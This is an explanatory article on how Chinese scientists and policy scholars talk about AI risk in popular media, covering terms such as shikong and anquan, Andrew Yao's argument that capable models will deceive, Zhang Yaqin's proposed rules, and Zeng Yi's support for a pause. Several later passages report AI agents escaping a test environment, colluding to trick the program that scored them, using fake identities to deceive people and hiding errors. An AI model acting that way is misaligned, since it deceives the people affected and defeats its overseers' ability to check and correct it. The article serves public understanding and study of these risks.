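# Chinese Scientists and Public Intellectuals on AI Risk in Popular Media

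## Who speaks, through which media, and in what words

Chinese scientists and policy scholars have publicly debated the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 2010s, and more often since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They speak on state television, in newspapers, at conferences and in lecture halls, and their words circulate on WeChat, which much of China uses for messaging and reading. Some warn that people could lose control of future systems. Others worry more about fraud and bias, or say that slowing AI development would be the bigger mistake.

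Most of these speakers are professors. Company executives often dominate arguments about AI policy in the United States. According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), Chinese business leaders are less willing or able to steer the public debate, and academics fill the government's advisory bodies. A public warning from a dean at a leading university therefore carries some official standing.

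### The speakers

Andrew Yao (姚期智, Yao Qizhi) is a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and, since April 2024, the College of AI. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2000. He taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before moving to Beijing in 2004, according to Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*. Much of his influence comes through the "Yao Class", a very selective undergraduate programme. TIME's *Andrew Yao* reports that his students founded the software company Megvii and the self-driving firm Pony.ai.

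Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤, often Ya-Qin Zhang in English) came to the subject from industry. He spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran the Asian research laboratory and chaired Microsoft China, and was president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019, according to Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*. He then became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and he has been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned to survey the evidence.

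Zeng Yi (曾毅) is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI and on ethics. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists the posts that made him a public figure: founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and board member of China's national committee on AI governance.

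Xue Lan (薛澜), a public policy scholar, chairs that national committee and leads both the Institute for AI International Governance and Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. The University of Hong Kong introduced him at a 2026 conference as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Of the speakers discussed here, he is the closest to rule-making. In 2021 the committee issued ethical norms for AI through the Ministry of Science and Technology, including a clause about keeping AI under human control.

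Fu Ying (傅莹), a career diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs, now runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She has no technical background. Her authority comes from her time at the ministry and from years of security talks with American think tanks, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes.

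Several other prominent figures run or have run laboratories that build AI. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) of Peking University chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhou Bowen (周伯文), formerly of IBM and the retailer JD.com, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The state backs both laboratories. Zhang Bo (张钹) helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that this gives him a commercial reason to stress the danger. Gao Wen (高文), who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, has lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI. He co-authored a 2021 paper on the possible catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, but in 2024 he called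 AGI a distant prospect.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023 for meetings that end in joint statements, with Yao as one of the main conveners. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which governments set up to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that it mainly represented China abroad, and they saw little sign that it would test models itself. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai since 2018, is the country's most prominent yearly AI gathering.

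### The media and who controls them

Party and state bodies at different levels own or supervise nearly all Chinese news organisations. China Central Television (CCTV) and China National Radio (CNR) belong to China Media Group, which answers to the Party's propaganda department. The news agency Xinhua belongs to the State Council.

These outlets pass material to one another, sometimes word for word. On 14 September 2026 a government standards committee published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of non-binding guidelines. That evening Xinhua's website posted *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement copied from the WeChat account of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Three days later CNR's website reposted *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an item from CCTV's news app in which three named experts explained the document. Two of them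 work for institutions that Xinhua's notice had named among the drafters, which a viewer who saw "experts say" could not easily have known. Because outlets repost one another's material, a count of the outlets that carried a message may include the same text several times.

Newspapers have a similar hierarchy. *People's Daily* is the official paper of the Party's Central Committee, and the more combative *Global Times* belongs to the same group. *Guangming Daily* is another central Party paper, read by academics and teachers. City papers such as *Beijing Daily* and Shanghai's *Jiefang Daily* belong to the municipal Party committees. Foreign warnings also reach readers through these newspapers. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* report on three researchers at the American AI company Anthropic who feared that AI could destroy humanity within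 the decade. *Global Times* had taken the story from the American outlet Axios, and Cowhig translated a copy posted on Guangming Online's account.

Business media write for investors and managers, but some are state-owned. Yicai (第一财经), a financial news group with a television channel, a newspaper and a website, belongs to Shanghai Media Group, which the city government owns.

Universities also publish lectures on their own websites, without going through a newspaper editor. Their presidents are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. Whether a lecture was meant for a domestic audience has to be checked case by case. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* reports in English on a lecture he gave there on 5 November 2025. The talk took place in Beijing, but the academy, a college of Peking University, recruits students from around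 the world, so many in the room may have been foreigners. Xue Lan's lecture at a Tsinghua conference in the summer of 2026 was more clearly domestic, since he spoke in Chinese at a mainland venue, chiefly for mainland listeners. A Tsinghua institute posted it on its WeChat account on 30 July. Xue reviewed and revised the English translation that Pekingnology published, so it may not match the Chinese at every point.

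Most of these channels use WeChat, where ministries, newspapers, universities, companies and individual technology writers all run public accounts. The private company Tencent owns the platform, which has more than a billion users, according to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*. WeChat is still subject to state control, because Tencent has to enforce the internet regulator's rules on what users may post.

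Experienced speakers avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a well-known scientist may at times repeat a line that officials have given him, so a public warning does not always show what the speaker thinks. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts have considerable room where the leadership has not settled on a view, and that what they choose to raise there is some evidence of what they think. The essay also says that a few may comment on AI safety mainly out of vanity, to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and that this is most likely where their interest is recent and shallow. It doubts that the warnings are staged for foreigners, since many come from Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English.

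### Shikong, shengcun fengxian and anquan

*Shikong* (失控) combines the characters for "lose" and "control". Chinese speakers use it for both skidding cars and machines in revolt. In the AI debate, its full meaning is that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system, but speakers and officials also use it for much less serious problems. Zhang Bo told an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary, by which he meant that engineers could not reliably steer neural networks. Guidelines that China's internet regulator and other bodies issued in May 2026 for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

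The heavier meaning also appears in official documents. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 edition of the governance framework included a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. The current edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the standards committee TC260, translates its principle 防范失控 as "preventing loss of control". Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means AI systems designing and training more capable successors with little human involvement. The framework also calls for attention and vigilance over whether the pace and direction of the technology will outrun human control. Chinese scientists who say *shikong* in 2026 are therefore using a word that regulators also use, and readers can tell how strongly they mean it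 only from the rest of the sentence.

*Shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), literally "survival risk", is the Chinese term for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. The Chinese term conveys extinction better than permanent damage, since people could survive and still lose any say over their future. Newspapers use blunter words. Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, headlined an explainer *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Will AI lose control and destroy humanity?"). The headline puts the cause and the outcome together in six characters, and the article then discusses them separately.

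*Anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble in translation. It covers both "safety", which concerns accidents and misbehaving systems, and "security", which concerns attacks and threats to the state. In July 2024 the Party leadership called in a major policy decision, that of the Third Plenum, for the country to 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Two English versions are possible:

- "Establish an AI *safety* supervision and regulation system." Regulators would check whether the systems themselves are dangerous, for instance whether a model escapes its operators' control.
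- "Establish an AI *security* supervision and regulation system." Regulators would guard against hackers, hostile powers and, in Chinese practice, politically unwelcome content.

The official English translation uses "safety", and Sheehan gives reasons to accept it. The clause appears in a passage on public hazards, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological risks, while the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. But the clause also comes directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, and the Party's own explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations without mentioning frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. "Safety" is still the better reading, though the sentence doesn't prove that the leadership was thinking of AI escaping human control.

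English translations can also use "security" where the subject is safety. The 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues is about an AGI that people cannot control, yet its English title refers to "security risks". TC260 translates *anquan* as "safety" in the name of its framework and as "security" in its own name, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The official concept is also broad. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary on the framework, notes that it lists ideological threats, "cognitive warfare" and supply cuts caused by foreign export controls alongside the dangers that American legislators discuss. A Chinese official who promises more work on AI *anquan* may mean any of these.

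*Anquan* also appears in the formula that accompanies nearly every official statement on the subject, "development and security" (发展和安全并重), which means that AI should be advanced and its dangers managed at the same time. The two do not always get equal weight. In the framework, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence that puts them on an equal footing with *anquan*. Policy advisers also like to quote an older Party saying that a failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying on 15 September 2026 that Beijing gives equal emphasis to development and security and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". "Security" and "safe" read as two ideas in English, but both are normally *anquan*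 in Chinese.

### Four kinds of warning

When a Chinese newspaper reports that a scientist has warned about AI, the scientist may have said any of four quite different things.

Some warnings are about present harms from existing AI systems, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal data, invented facts and lost jobs. These warnings don't depend on assumptions about future technology, and an official can act on them without endorsing any theory of machine intelligence. Ordinary accidents also count as present harms as long as someone can still turn the system off.

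Misuse (滥用, *lanyong*) means that people use a working system to do damage. Deepfake fraud is an everyday example, and help with a chemical weapon is an extreme one. Zhang Bo separates misuse from *wuyong* (误用), unintended harm through error, because misuse calls for law and public pressure, while *wuyong* calls for testing and supervision throughout development. Misuse can be a government's main concern. According to Thorbecke, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, put deepfakes, influence operations and cyberattacks at the top of his concerns in an essay published on 13 September 2026, and did not mention human extinction.

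In a loss of control, the system itself is the problem, because it pursues something its operators did not want and they cannot stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lianhe Zaobao wrote that one such intrusion is still far from the full loss of control that the International AI Safety Report describes, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. The report's February 2026 edition had concluded that existing systems lacked the full set of abilities needed to cause this. The July break-in is good evidence that agents can get past particular barriers, but much weaker evidence that people could not regain control of them.

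AI could cause human extinction in more than one way. A system beyond control might wipe out humanity, but so might people who use an obedient system to make a pathogen. The IDAIS statements mention both rogue AI and malicious use. Loss of control (*shikong*) also doesn't have to end in extinction. Lianhe Zaobao's explainer notes that a threat to human survival would require damage that is wider and harder to halt. A speaker can therefore believe that *shikong* is likely but extinction is not.

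Chinese officials classify the risks differently. TC260 divides them into risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and "derivative" risks to society at large. Because the classes are based on where a risk arises rather than how severe it could be, an official who promises attention to "inherent risks" might mean faulty training data or a machine that nobody can switch off.

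## Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin on deception and loss of control

Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin both tell Chinese audiences that people could lose control of advanced AI. Yao argues that very capable models are coming quickly, that nobody can prove how they will behave, and that they will mislead people once they are clever enough. Zhang says less about why control might fail and more about the kinds of risk and the rules he wants. Both also expect AI to bring great wealth, and Zhang writes far more about the gains than the dangers.

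### Yao's argument

Yao spoke to Yicai during WAIC in July 2025. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), which Yicai published on 28 July, reports that he said AGI was arriving faster than anticipated and that people therefore had to strengthen safety governance. The article is from Yicai's English edition, so it may not follow Yao's own words closely.

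Yao was concerned because AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees. His field is the theory of computation, where researchers prove their results. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine will put any list in order, including lists that nobody has tried. Engineers build a large language model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model does well on examples, and then they test it. However many tests they run, they have no proof of what the model will do with a request that nobody tested.

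Yao was more reserved about control itself. According to Jin, he pointed out that "several experts" had argued in recent years that AI may become smarter than humans once AGI arrives, and so hard to control. He was relaying their view and cited no experiment for it.

The claim about deception comes from a different occasion. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao as warning, not long after the founding of CnAISDA, that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". He also called for attention to "existential risks". MIRI took the remarks from an article by Vanessa Cai in the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. MIRI is an American institute that has long warned about superhuman AI, so it has an obvious interest in Chinese scientists who share its fears. If Yao spoke in Chinese and used the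 everyday verb 会 (*hui*), he could have meant that such models "will" deceive people or that they "can", and the second claim is much easier to defend.

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. AGI is arriving faster than people expected.
2. Nobody can give the guarantees for large models that theorists give for ordinary algorithms.
3. Sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.
4. People will then struggle to control AI, and the danger may be existential.

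This is a reconstruction, since Yao made the first two points to Yicai and the third elsewhere. Jin's article doesn't mention deception, which is a little surprising because Yao had just attended a meeting on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) with Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists that meeting among its past dialogues.

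The second and third steps are more worrying together than either is alone. Many useful products have no mathematical proof of safety. Drug companies rely on trials instead, and a drug can't behave better because it is being tested. A model that deceives people might, and good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves afterwards. If Yao is right about deception, engineers can't simply make up for the missing proofs with more testing.

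In the Yicai interview, he called for stronger safety governance but proposed no specific law, test or budget. He said that people worldwide could enjoy a better life if governments and developers did this well. He also recommended Shanghai as a place for the work because the city could attract experts from overseas.

Yao has discussed AI safety before Chinese audiences since at least 10 June 2023. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports that he held a public dialogue on safety and alignment that day with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell at a conference in Beijing. On 28 August 2026, he welcomed new graduate students to Tsinghua's College of AI in a speech that OhmyNews published in Korean translation. He told them that AI may one day produce ideas too deep for them to understand, and that humans must therefore keep control of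 the direction. He said they should try to be "the boss of AI" rather than lazily letting it search without limit and then tell them what to do.

In this version, people hand over decisions because it's easier or because they can no longer follow the reasoning. The system doesn't have to deceive anyone or do anything else wrong. Yao was giving career advice. He discussed control in a few sentences near the end and didn't present this as a danger to humanity.

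### Zhang's risks and remedies

Zhang set out three classes of risk in an undated Chinese text on the website of Tsinghua AIR, the AI industry institute he founded. He mentions a meeting in Beijing on 10 March "this year", which places the text in 2024.

Zhang's first class of risk concerns information, because large models can convincingly imitate voices, pictures and video. He cites people who had already impersonated Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the American presidential campaign. The second class begins when AI moves into physical and biological systems. He expects this risk to grow exponentially as finance, the military and other fields come to depend on large models, and a model that goes out of control (失控) or is used by bad actors could do great harm. The third class is existential risk (生存风险).

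Loss of control and misuse thus belong to the same class, although they require different defences. Zhang is not alone in using *shikong* loosely. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the word as applied to AI. The glossary distinguishes two meanings: a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. Zhang's phrase, in which the model "goes out of control", could have either meaning.

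Zhang's nuclear comparison belongs to the third class. He writes that large models may bring risks comparable to nuclear weapons and pandemics (与核武器、流行病相当的风险), comparing only the size of the possible harm. He immediately adds that AI research and products are still at an early stage, so people have a chance to redirect them if they take the risks seriously.

Zhang's dates for AGI vary. In the undated text he puts it ten or even twenty years away. *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"; Zhang, 2024), dated 6 June 2024, gives 15 to 20 years, or roughly 2039 to 2044. He divides the period by what he calls a "new Turing test", which checks whether AI can match people in a given field. He expects AI to pass it within five years for language, images, sound and video, within ten for robots and other physical systems, and within twenty for biology and medicine. Since the other text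 has no exact date, it is unclear whether he lengthened or shortened his estimate.

Neither figure should be taken as Zhang's current view. In late 2025 he wrote *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), the opening editorial for an issue of *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报), a Chinese journal for scientists (Zhang, 2025). He gives years for self-driving cars, robot dexterity and the consolidation of AI companies, but no date for AGI. He also uses the abbreviation AGI for a slightly different term, 通用智能体 ("general-purpose agent"), and expects agents with real autonomy to emerge from the current shift in the technology.

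Zhang's proposals are much more specific than Yao's. He rejects the view, which he attributes to people in the technical community, that engineers should finish the models first and leave regulators to deal with them afterwards. "This is wrong" (这是不对的), he writes in the undated text, because by then it may be too late. He would grade models by risk. Ordinary models would need little supervision, but models like Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would have to be supervised.

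Zhang wants registration to be compulsory for AI systems above certain capability thresholds, including open-source copies and derivatives, so that governments can see emerging risks. A comparison with Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* shows that his wording closely follows the joint statement from a scientists' meeting he attended in Britain in October 2023. He also adopted the statement's call for red lines and rapid shutdown. Chinese readers therefore got proposals that foreign scientists had already agreed to, in a text that presents them as recommendations to government. The five proposals in his text of 6 June 2024, which begin with grading, do not include compulsory registration.

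Both texts discuss labelling. Zhang wants platforms to label AI-generated content and digital humans as they label advertisements, though he complains in passing that advertisement labels have become harder to see. He would also tie every robot or software agent to a legally responsible person or company, so that investigators could trace a failure to someone.

In the undated text, he asks for 10 per cent of investment to go to research on risk. In June 2024 he asks for 10 per cent or more, and makes clear that he means a share of the money going into large models. He addresses companies, national foundations and research institutes, and he wants technical work on the risks as well as policy papers.

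The red lines in the June text, too, would bar AI from copying or improving itself unless people explicitly agreed and helped, and from increasing its power inappropriately. Yet a few pages earlier, in his account of where the technology is heading, Zhang welcomes agents that achieve "a high degree of self-iteration, upgrading and optimisation" (高度的自我迭代、升级和优化), which is close to recursive self-improvement. The two passages are compatible if people approve each round, but he doesn't explain how they would do so once agents improve themselves routinely, when his rule would be hardest to enforce.

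Neither 2024 text mentions deception, but the 2025 editorial presents it as an existing problem. Zhang writes that model deception, escape from constraints and resistance to human supervision (模型欺骗、约束逃逸，以及对人类监管的抵制) are becoming more prominent, especially when developers release new versions. He also warns that autonomous agents will be hard to predict and could set off chain reactions, and that the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse has risen from "low" to "medium". He does not say whose scale that is, and the two-page editorial gives no sources for these claims.

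The editorial contains neither *shikong* nor *shengcun fengxian*. That is weak evidence of a change of mind, because deception and resistance to supervision are much of what people mean by a loss of control, and a short editorial about opportunity is unlikely to discuss extinction. Zhang has also continued to address the subject. In May 2026 his institute, Tsinghua AIR, named him and Yao in the headline of a Chinese-language post about a joint warning on AI-driven attacks, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

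### How much is warning and how much is optimism

Five paragraphs of Jin's short article on Yao report his views. Three are mainly about the dangers, though in one Yao first grants that AGI will bring many commercial applications. The fourth balances unpredictable social change against a better life for everyone if safety governance works. In the fifth, Yao praises Shanghai, but as a centre for governing AI safely. The article doesn't mention Chinese models, Chinese companies or the race with the United States. Most of the interview, as Yicai edited it, is therefore warning, though a full transcript might be more balanced.

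Yao can sound much more hopeful. At WAIC a year earlier, he said that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage, but also that a tenfold rise in everyone's efficiency could lift world output from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*). The second figure just multiplies current output by ten, so it is a weak forecast. In the August 2026 speech, he told students that good teachers and good students together would advance the country's AI, though he also said that AI would replace many jobs.

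Zhang, by contrast, writes mostly about subjects other than risk. His undated text has eight headings, and two of them are about risk, though he also puts four recommendations on governance under the first. The rest deals with industry, energy use, robots and research. He expects the opportunity in AI to be at least 100 times as large as in the era of personal computers. He writes that China was "almost entirely copying America" in the PC era but ended up doing better in mobile payments, short video and messaging. He also looks ahead fifty or a hundred years to a fusion of silicon-based and carbon-based life that would make people "superhuman" in some respects.

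One of the 2025 editorial's five numbered parts is about risk, and the next is about China's place in the industry. Zhang predicts that by 2026 the world will have eight to ten leading developers of general-purpose frontier models, three or four of them Chinese, and that China will compete on efficiency and low prices. He closes by asking readers to face the risks with a strong sense of responsibility while fully embracing the benefits. The title and the summary on the first page describe the opportunity but don't mention deception.

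Zhang may be more worried about AI risk than the little space he gives it suggests, since he runs an institute for industrial AI research and editors presumably ask him about industry. But the amount of space does affect what readers take away. A reader of Jin's article would probably remember that a Turing laureate is worried about control, while a reader of Zhang's editorial would probably remember that China is doing well.

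### Which steps have evidence behind them

Yao's first step, that AGI is coming faster than expected, depends on whose expectations he meant, and he gave Yicai no date. His best evidence came later, in the August 2026 speech, when he told students that over the past year AI had independently solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. People gave a machine a problem, and it returned a solution after searching for several days. Yao said many people had thought such abstract work was safe from AI. He also said AI might run into limits because computing resources can't grow forever.

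Zhang writes in his editorial that the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months, and that accuracy on complex tasks has passed "the key threshold" of 50 per cent. These figures appear to come from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. If so, Zhang misread the second one. METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, so 50 per cent is part of the definition, not a level that models have reached. Either way, the rapid growth is real. Any timeline for AGI is still a forecast, and Zhang's own estimates in 2024 were much less urgent than Yao's remark a year later.

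The second step accurately describes the mathematics and needs no experiment. Nobody has a general proof of how a large model will behave, so people lack one kind of assurance, but this does not show that the models are likely to cause harm.

Researchers have tested the third step more than any other. AI systems can learn to deceive, and the survey *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2023) had already identified more than a dozen that did. One was CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta wanted it to be "largely honest and helpful" to its partners, but the survey classes its play as manipulation. However, a program that learns to lie in a game where lying helps is only modest evidence about a general-purpose assistant.

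The evidence on general-purpose models is more recent, and some of it comes from people close to Yao. In *DECEPTIONBENCH*, Huang, Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in realistic scenarios and argue that such behaviour emerges as language models become more capable. Some of the team work at Tsinghua's College of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Yao is dean of both, according to his IDAIS profile. Yao and Zhang also sit on the senior advisory panel for *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Peking University. Both men therefore have good access to this research, but their panel seats don't show which results they rely on when they speak in public.

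In 2026, examples began to appear outside test scenarios. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in early August that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities, unprompted, to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour in its models over the previous six months. The cases included models that concealed errors, according to Lianhe Zaobao, which also reports that investigators found the agents behind July's break-in at Hugging Face had worked together on ways to trick or alter the program that scored them.

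That last case bears on the link between Yao's second and third steps because the agents attacked the scoring program that people used to judge them. Reading a model's reasoning can only partly replace testing because, as Lianhe Zaobao explains, the steps a model displays may not fully reflect its internal computation. Still, outside investigators reconstructed what the agents had done in July, so it is possible to catch this kind of deception.

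Some commentators object to the word "deceive". A column in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that AI has no desires, only outcomes of its programming. Designers give a model goals such as being helpful, and when new instructions conflict with those goals, it sometimes protects the original ones, even by lying. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel similarly told Egan that the agents that escaped their test environments were amoral, not evil, and "didn't know they're cheating". If this is right, talk of scheming machines is misleading, and better-chosen goals might prevent some of the trouble. But Yao's argument depends only on how AI behaves. The fake identity still fooled the person who believed it, and an operator can lose control of a system that has no desires.

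The English version of Yao's sentence reads as a claim that deception follows from intelligence as such, which nobody has shown. According to Lianhe Zaobao's summary, the International AI Safety Report says the risk depends on a system's capabilities, whether it tends to act against people's wishes, and the environment people put it in. Yao's sentence covers only capability. Newer models are more capable, but developers also give them more tools and longer tasks, and outsiders watch them more closely, so reports of deception would probably rise even if the models' tendency to deceive stayed the same. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test models of different ability in identical situations. Hinton shares Yao's expectation and told Egan that smarter systems will have more complex intentions and more ability to escape control. He also said that "nobody really has a clue" about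 AI in ten years' time.

The fourth step is the most speculative. An AI that nobody can stop would have to do much more than deceive someone for an hour. It would have to carry out long tasks, hide signs of trouble and obstruct people trying to intervene, all at once and for long enough to matter. After the July break-in, OpenAI isolated the models involved and paused some training, so people could still intervene. When Lianhe Zaobao wrote about OpenAI's new barriers, nobody had independently checked whether they worked. Extinction would require a further chain of events that neither Yao nor Zhang spells out in these interviews and essays.

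If Yao is right about deception, some of Zhang's remedies would help more than others. Labels would show that a machine wrote a text, but not whether the text is false. Tying agents to a responsible owner would help after the damage was done. The research funding would help more, since engineers don't yet have a reliable way to detect a model that behaves well only when watched. Zhang's strongest measure is the shutdown rule, under which operators would immediately switch off any system that crossed a red line, along with all of its copies. But in his 2025 editorial he also expects about 80 per cent of the industry to be open source, and approves of this. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot recall it, and a government would have to find every copy before it could shut the model down.

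## Zeng Yi on ethics, consciousness and a pause in development

In 2023 Zeng Yi wanted developers to stop before they trained the next generation of models, whereas Zhang Yaqin's shutdown rule applies to a system that has already crossed a red line. Zeng signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, then defended his signature in a Shanghai newspaper. His later interviews deal more with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect, and with whether such a system could have morals of its own.

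### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

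Developers could have kept improving their existing models under the letter's proposal, which didn't call for a halt to AI research in general. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including Zeng's and that of Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Other Chinese experts backed the letter in the press, though this does not mean they signed it. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reports support from several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong, and complaints from practitioners that the letter sowed fear. On 3 April, the state's main English-language newspaper ran the commentary *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (China Daily, 2023). According to its photo caption, leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause.

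Zeng's own survey suggested that most people didn't want a pause in AI development. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng runs, describes an anonymous online questionnaire that 566 people across China had answered by 4 April. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, 27.4 per cent of the respondents supported a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65 per cent supported a six-month pause on all large models. The respondents were probably better informed than the general public, since 92 per cent knew about giant AI models before taking part. Rules were far more popular than a pause, and TIME (2023) reports that 91 per cent of respondents in a survey by Zeng's centre wanted mandatory safety and ethics frameworks.

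### Why he signed

The fullest Chinese-language account of his reasons is Shen Qiusha's interview in *Wenhui Bao*, a Shanghai daily, on 12 May 2023. It ran on the science page, and its headline was the question of why he had signed. The newspaper described the letter as a call to pause the "research and development" (研发) of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which is somewhat broader than a pause in training.

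Zeng said that generative models were developing so fast that potential risks could become actual ones within weeks. He said that companies were all building large models, but few talked about how to guard against the dangers. In his view, people were not fully prepared for the risks and had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively. He therefore thought it necessary to pause development for six months to deal with some of the risks and think.

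His term for "actual risk" was 实存风险 (*shicun fengxian*), which differs by one character from 生存风险, existential risk. A hurried translator could easily confuse the two and make the sentence much more alarming. He didn't mention extinction in the interview, and the dangers he described were fairly immediate. These were fabricated information, the loss of trust in what people see and hear, and the use of AI in place of people who can be held responsible.

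Zeng asked whether people could think through the risks and prevent them in six months, and answered "I think this is not enough" (我觉得这是不够的). He called the six months a trial period that would be better than no preparation. He didn't say how long a sufficient pause would last or what developers would have to show before they resumed. The letter did give a rough standard, that systems following the new rules should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

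Zeng considered the potential threat from AI as important as the climate crisis and said that AI's challenge to humanity "may be more urgent" (可能更紧迫). The interviewer had just asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. According to an article on the same page, Hinton had made nearly the same comparison. Zeng's point about speed supports urgency but doesn't establish that the two dangers are equal in size. The worst outcomes from AI are forecasts, while scientists can already measure past warming.

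In that article, Hinton also said that people know cutting carbon emissions would help with climate change, but don't know where to begin with AI. This makes safety research more pressing, but it is also a problem for the pause, because six months would have helped only if laboratories had known how to use the time.

Zeng also wanted laws and technical safeguards, and he called AI governance a compulsory exam question (必答题), no longer an optional one. Much of the interview was about ordinary life. He said cities should leave people space where they don't need AI, and he advised anxious parents that a child with spare time would do better to study psychology than to start on AI early.

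Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, was calmer on the same page. He pointed out that carmakers had fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale and airbags more than a century after the car was invented, and he thought governments were responding to generative AI in reasonable time. According to the accompanying article, the signatories were worried about AI's effect on the meaning of human life, not about it overtaking human intelligence. That is an odd reading, because a few lines earlier the article had included a translation of the letter's question about building nonhuman minds that might surpass and replace people.

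### Ants and human conduct

Zeng has warned that, in the long term, a superintelligence may see humans as humans now see ants. If people can't be kind to other forms of life, he asks, why should it be kind to them? He concludes that the biggest bottleneck to coexistence "lies in humans, not AI". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) gives the statement in English and dates it to 2023.

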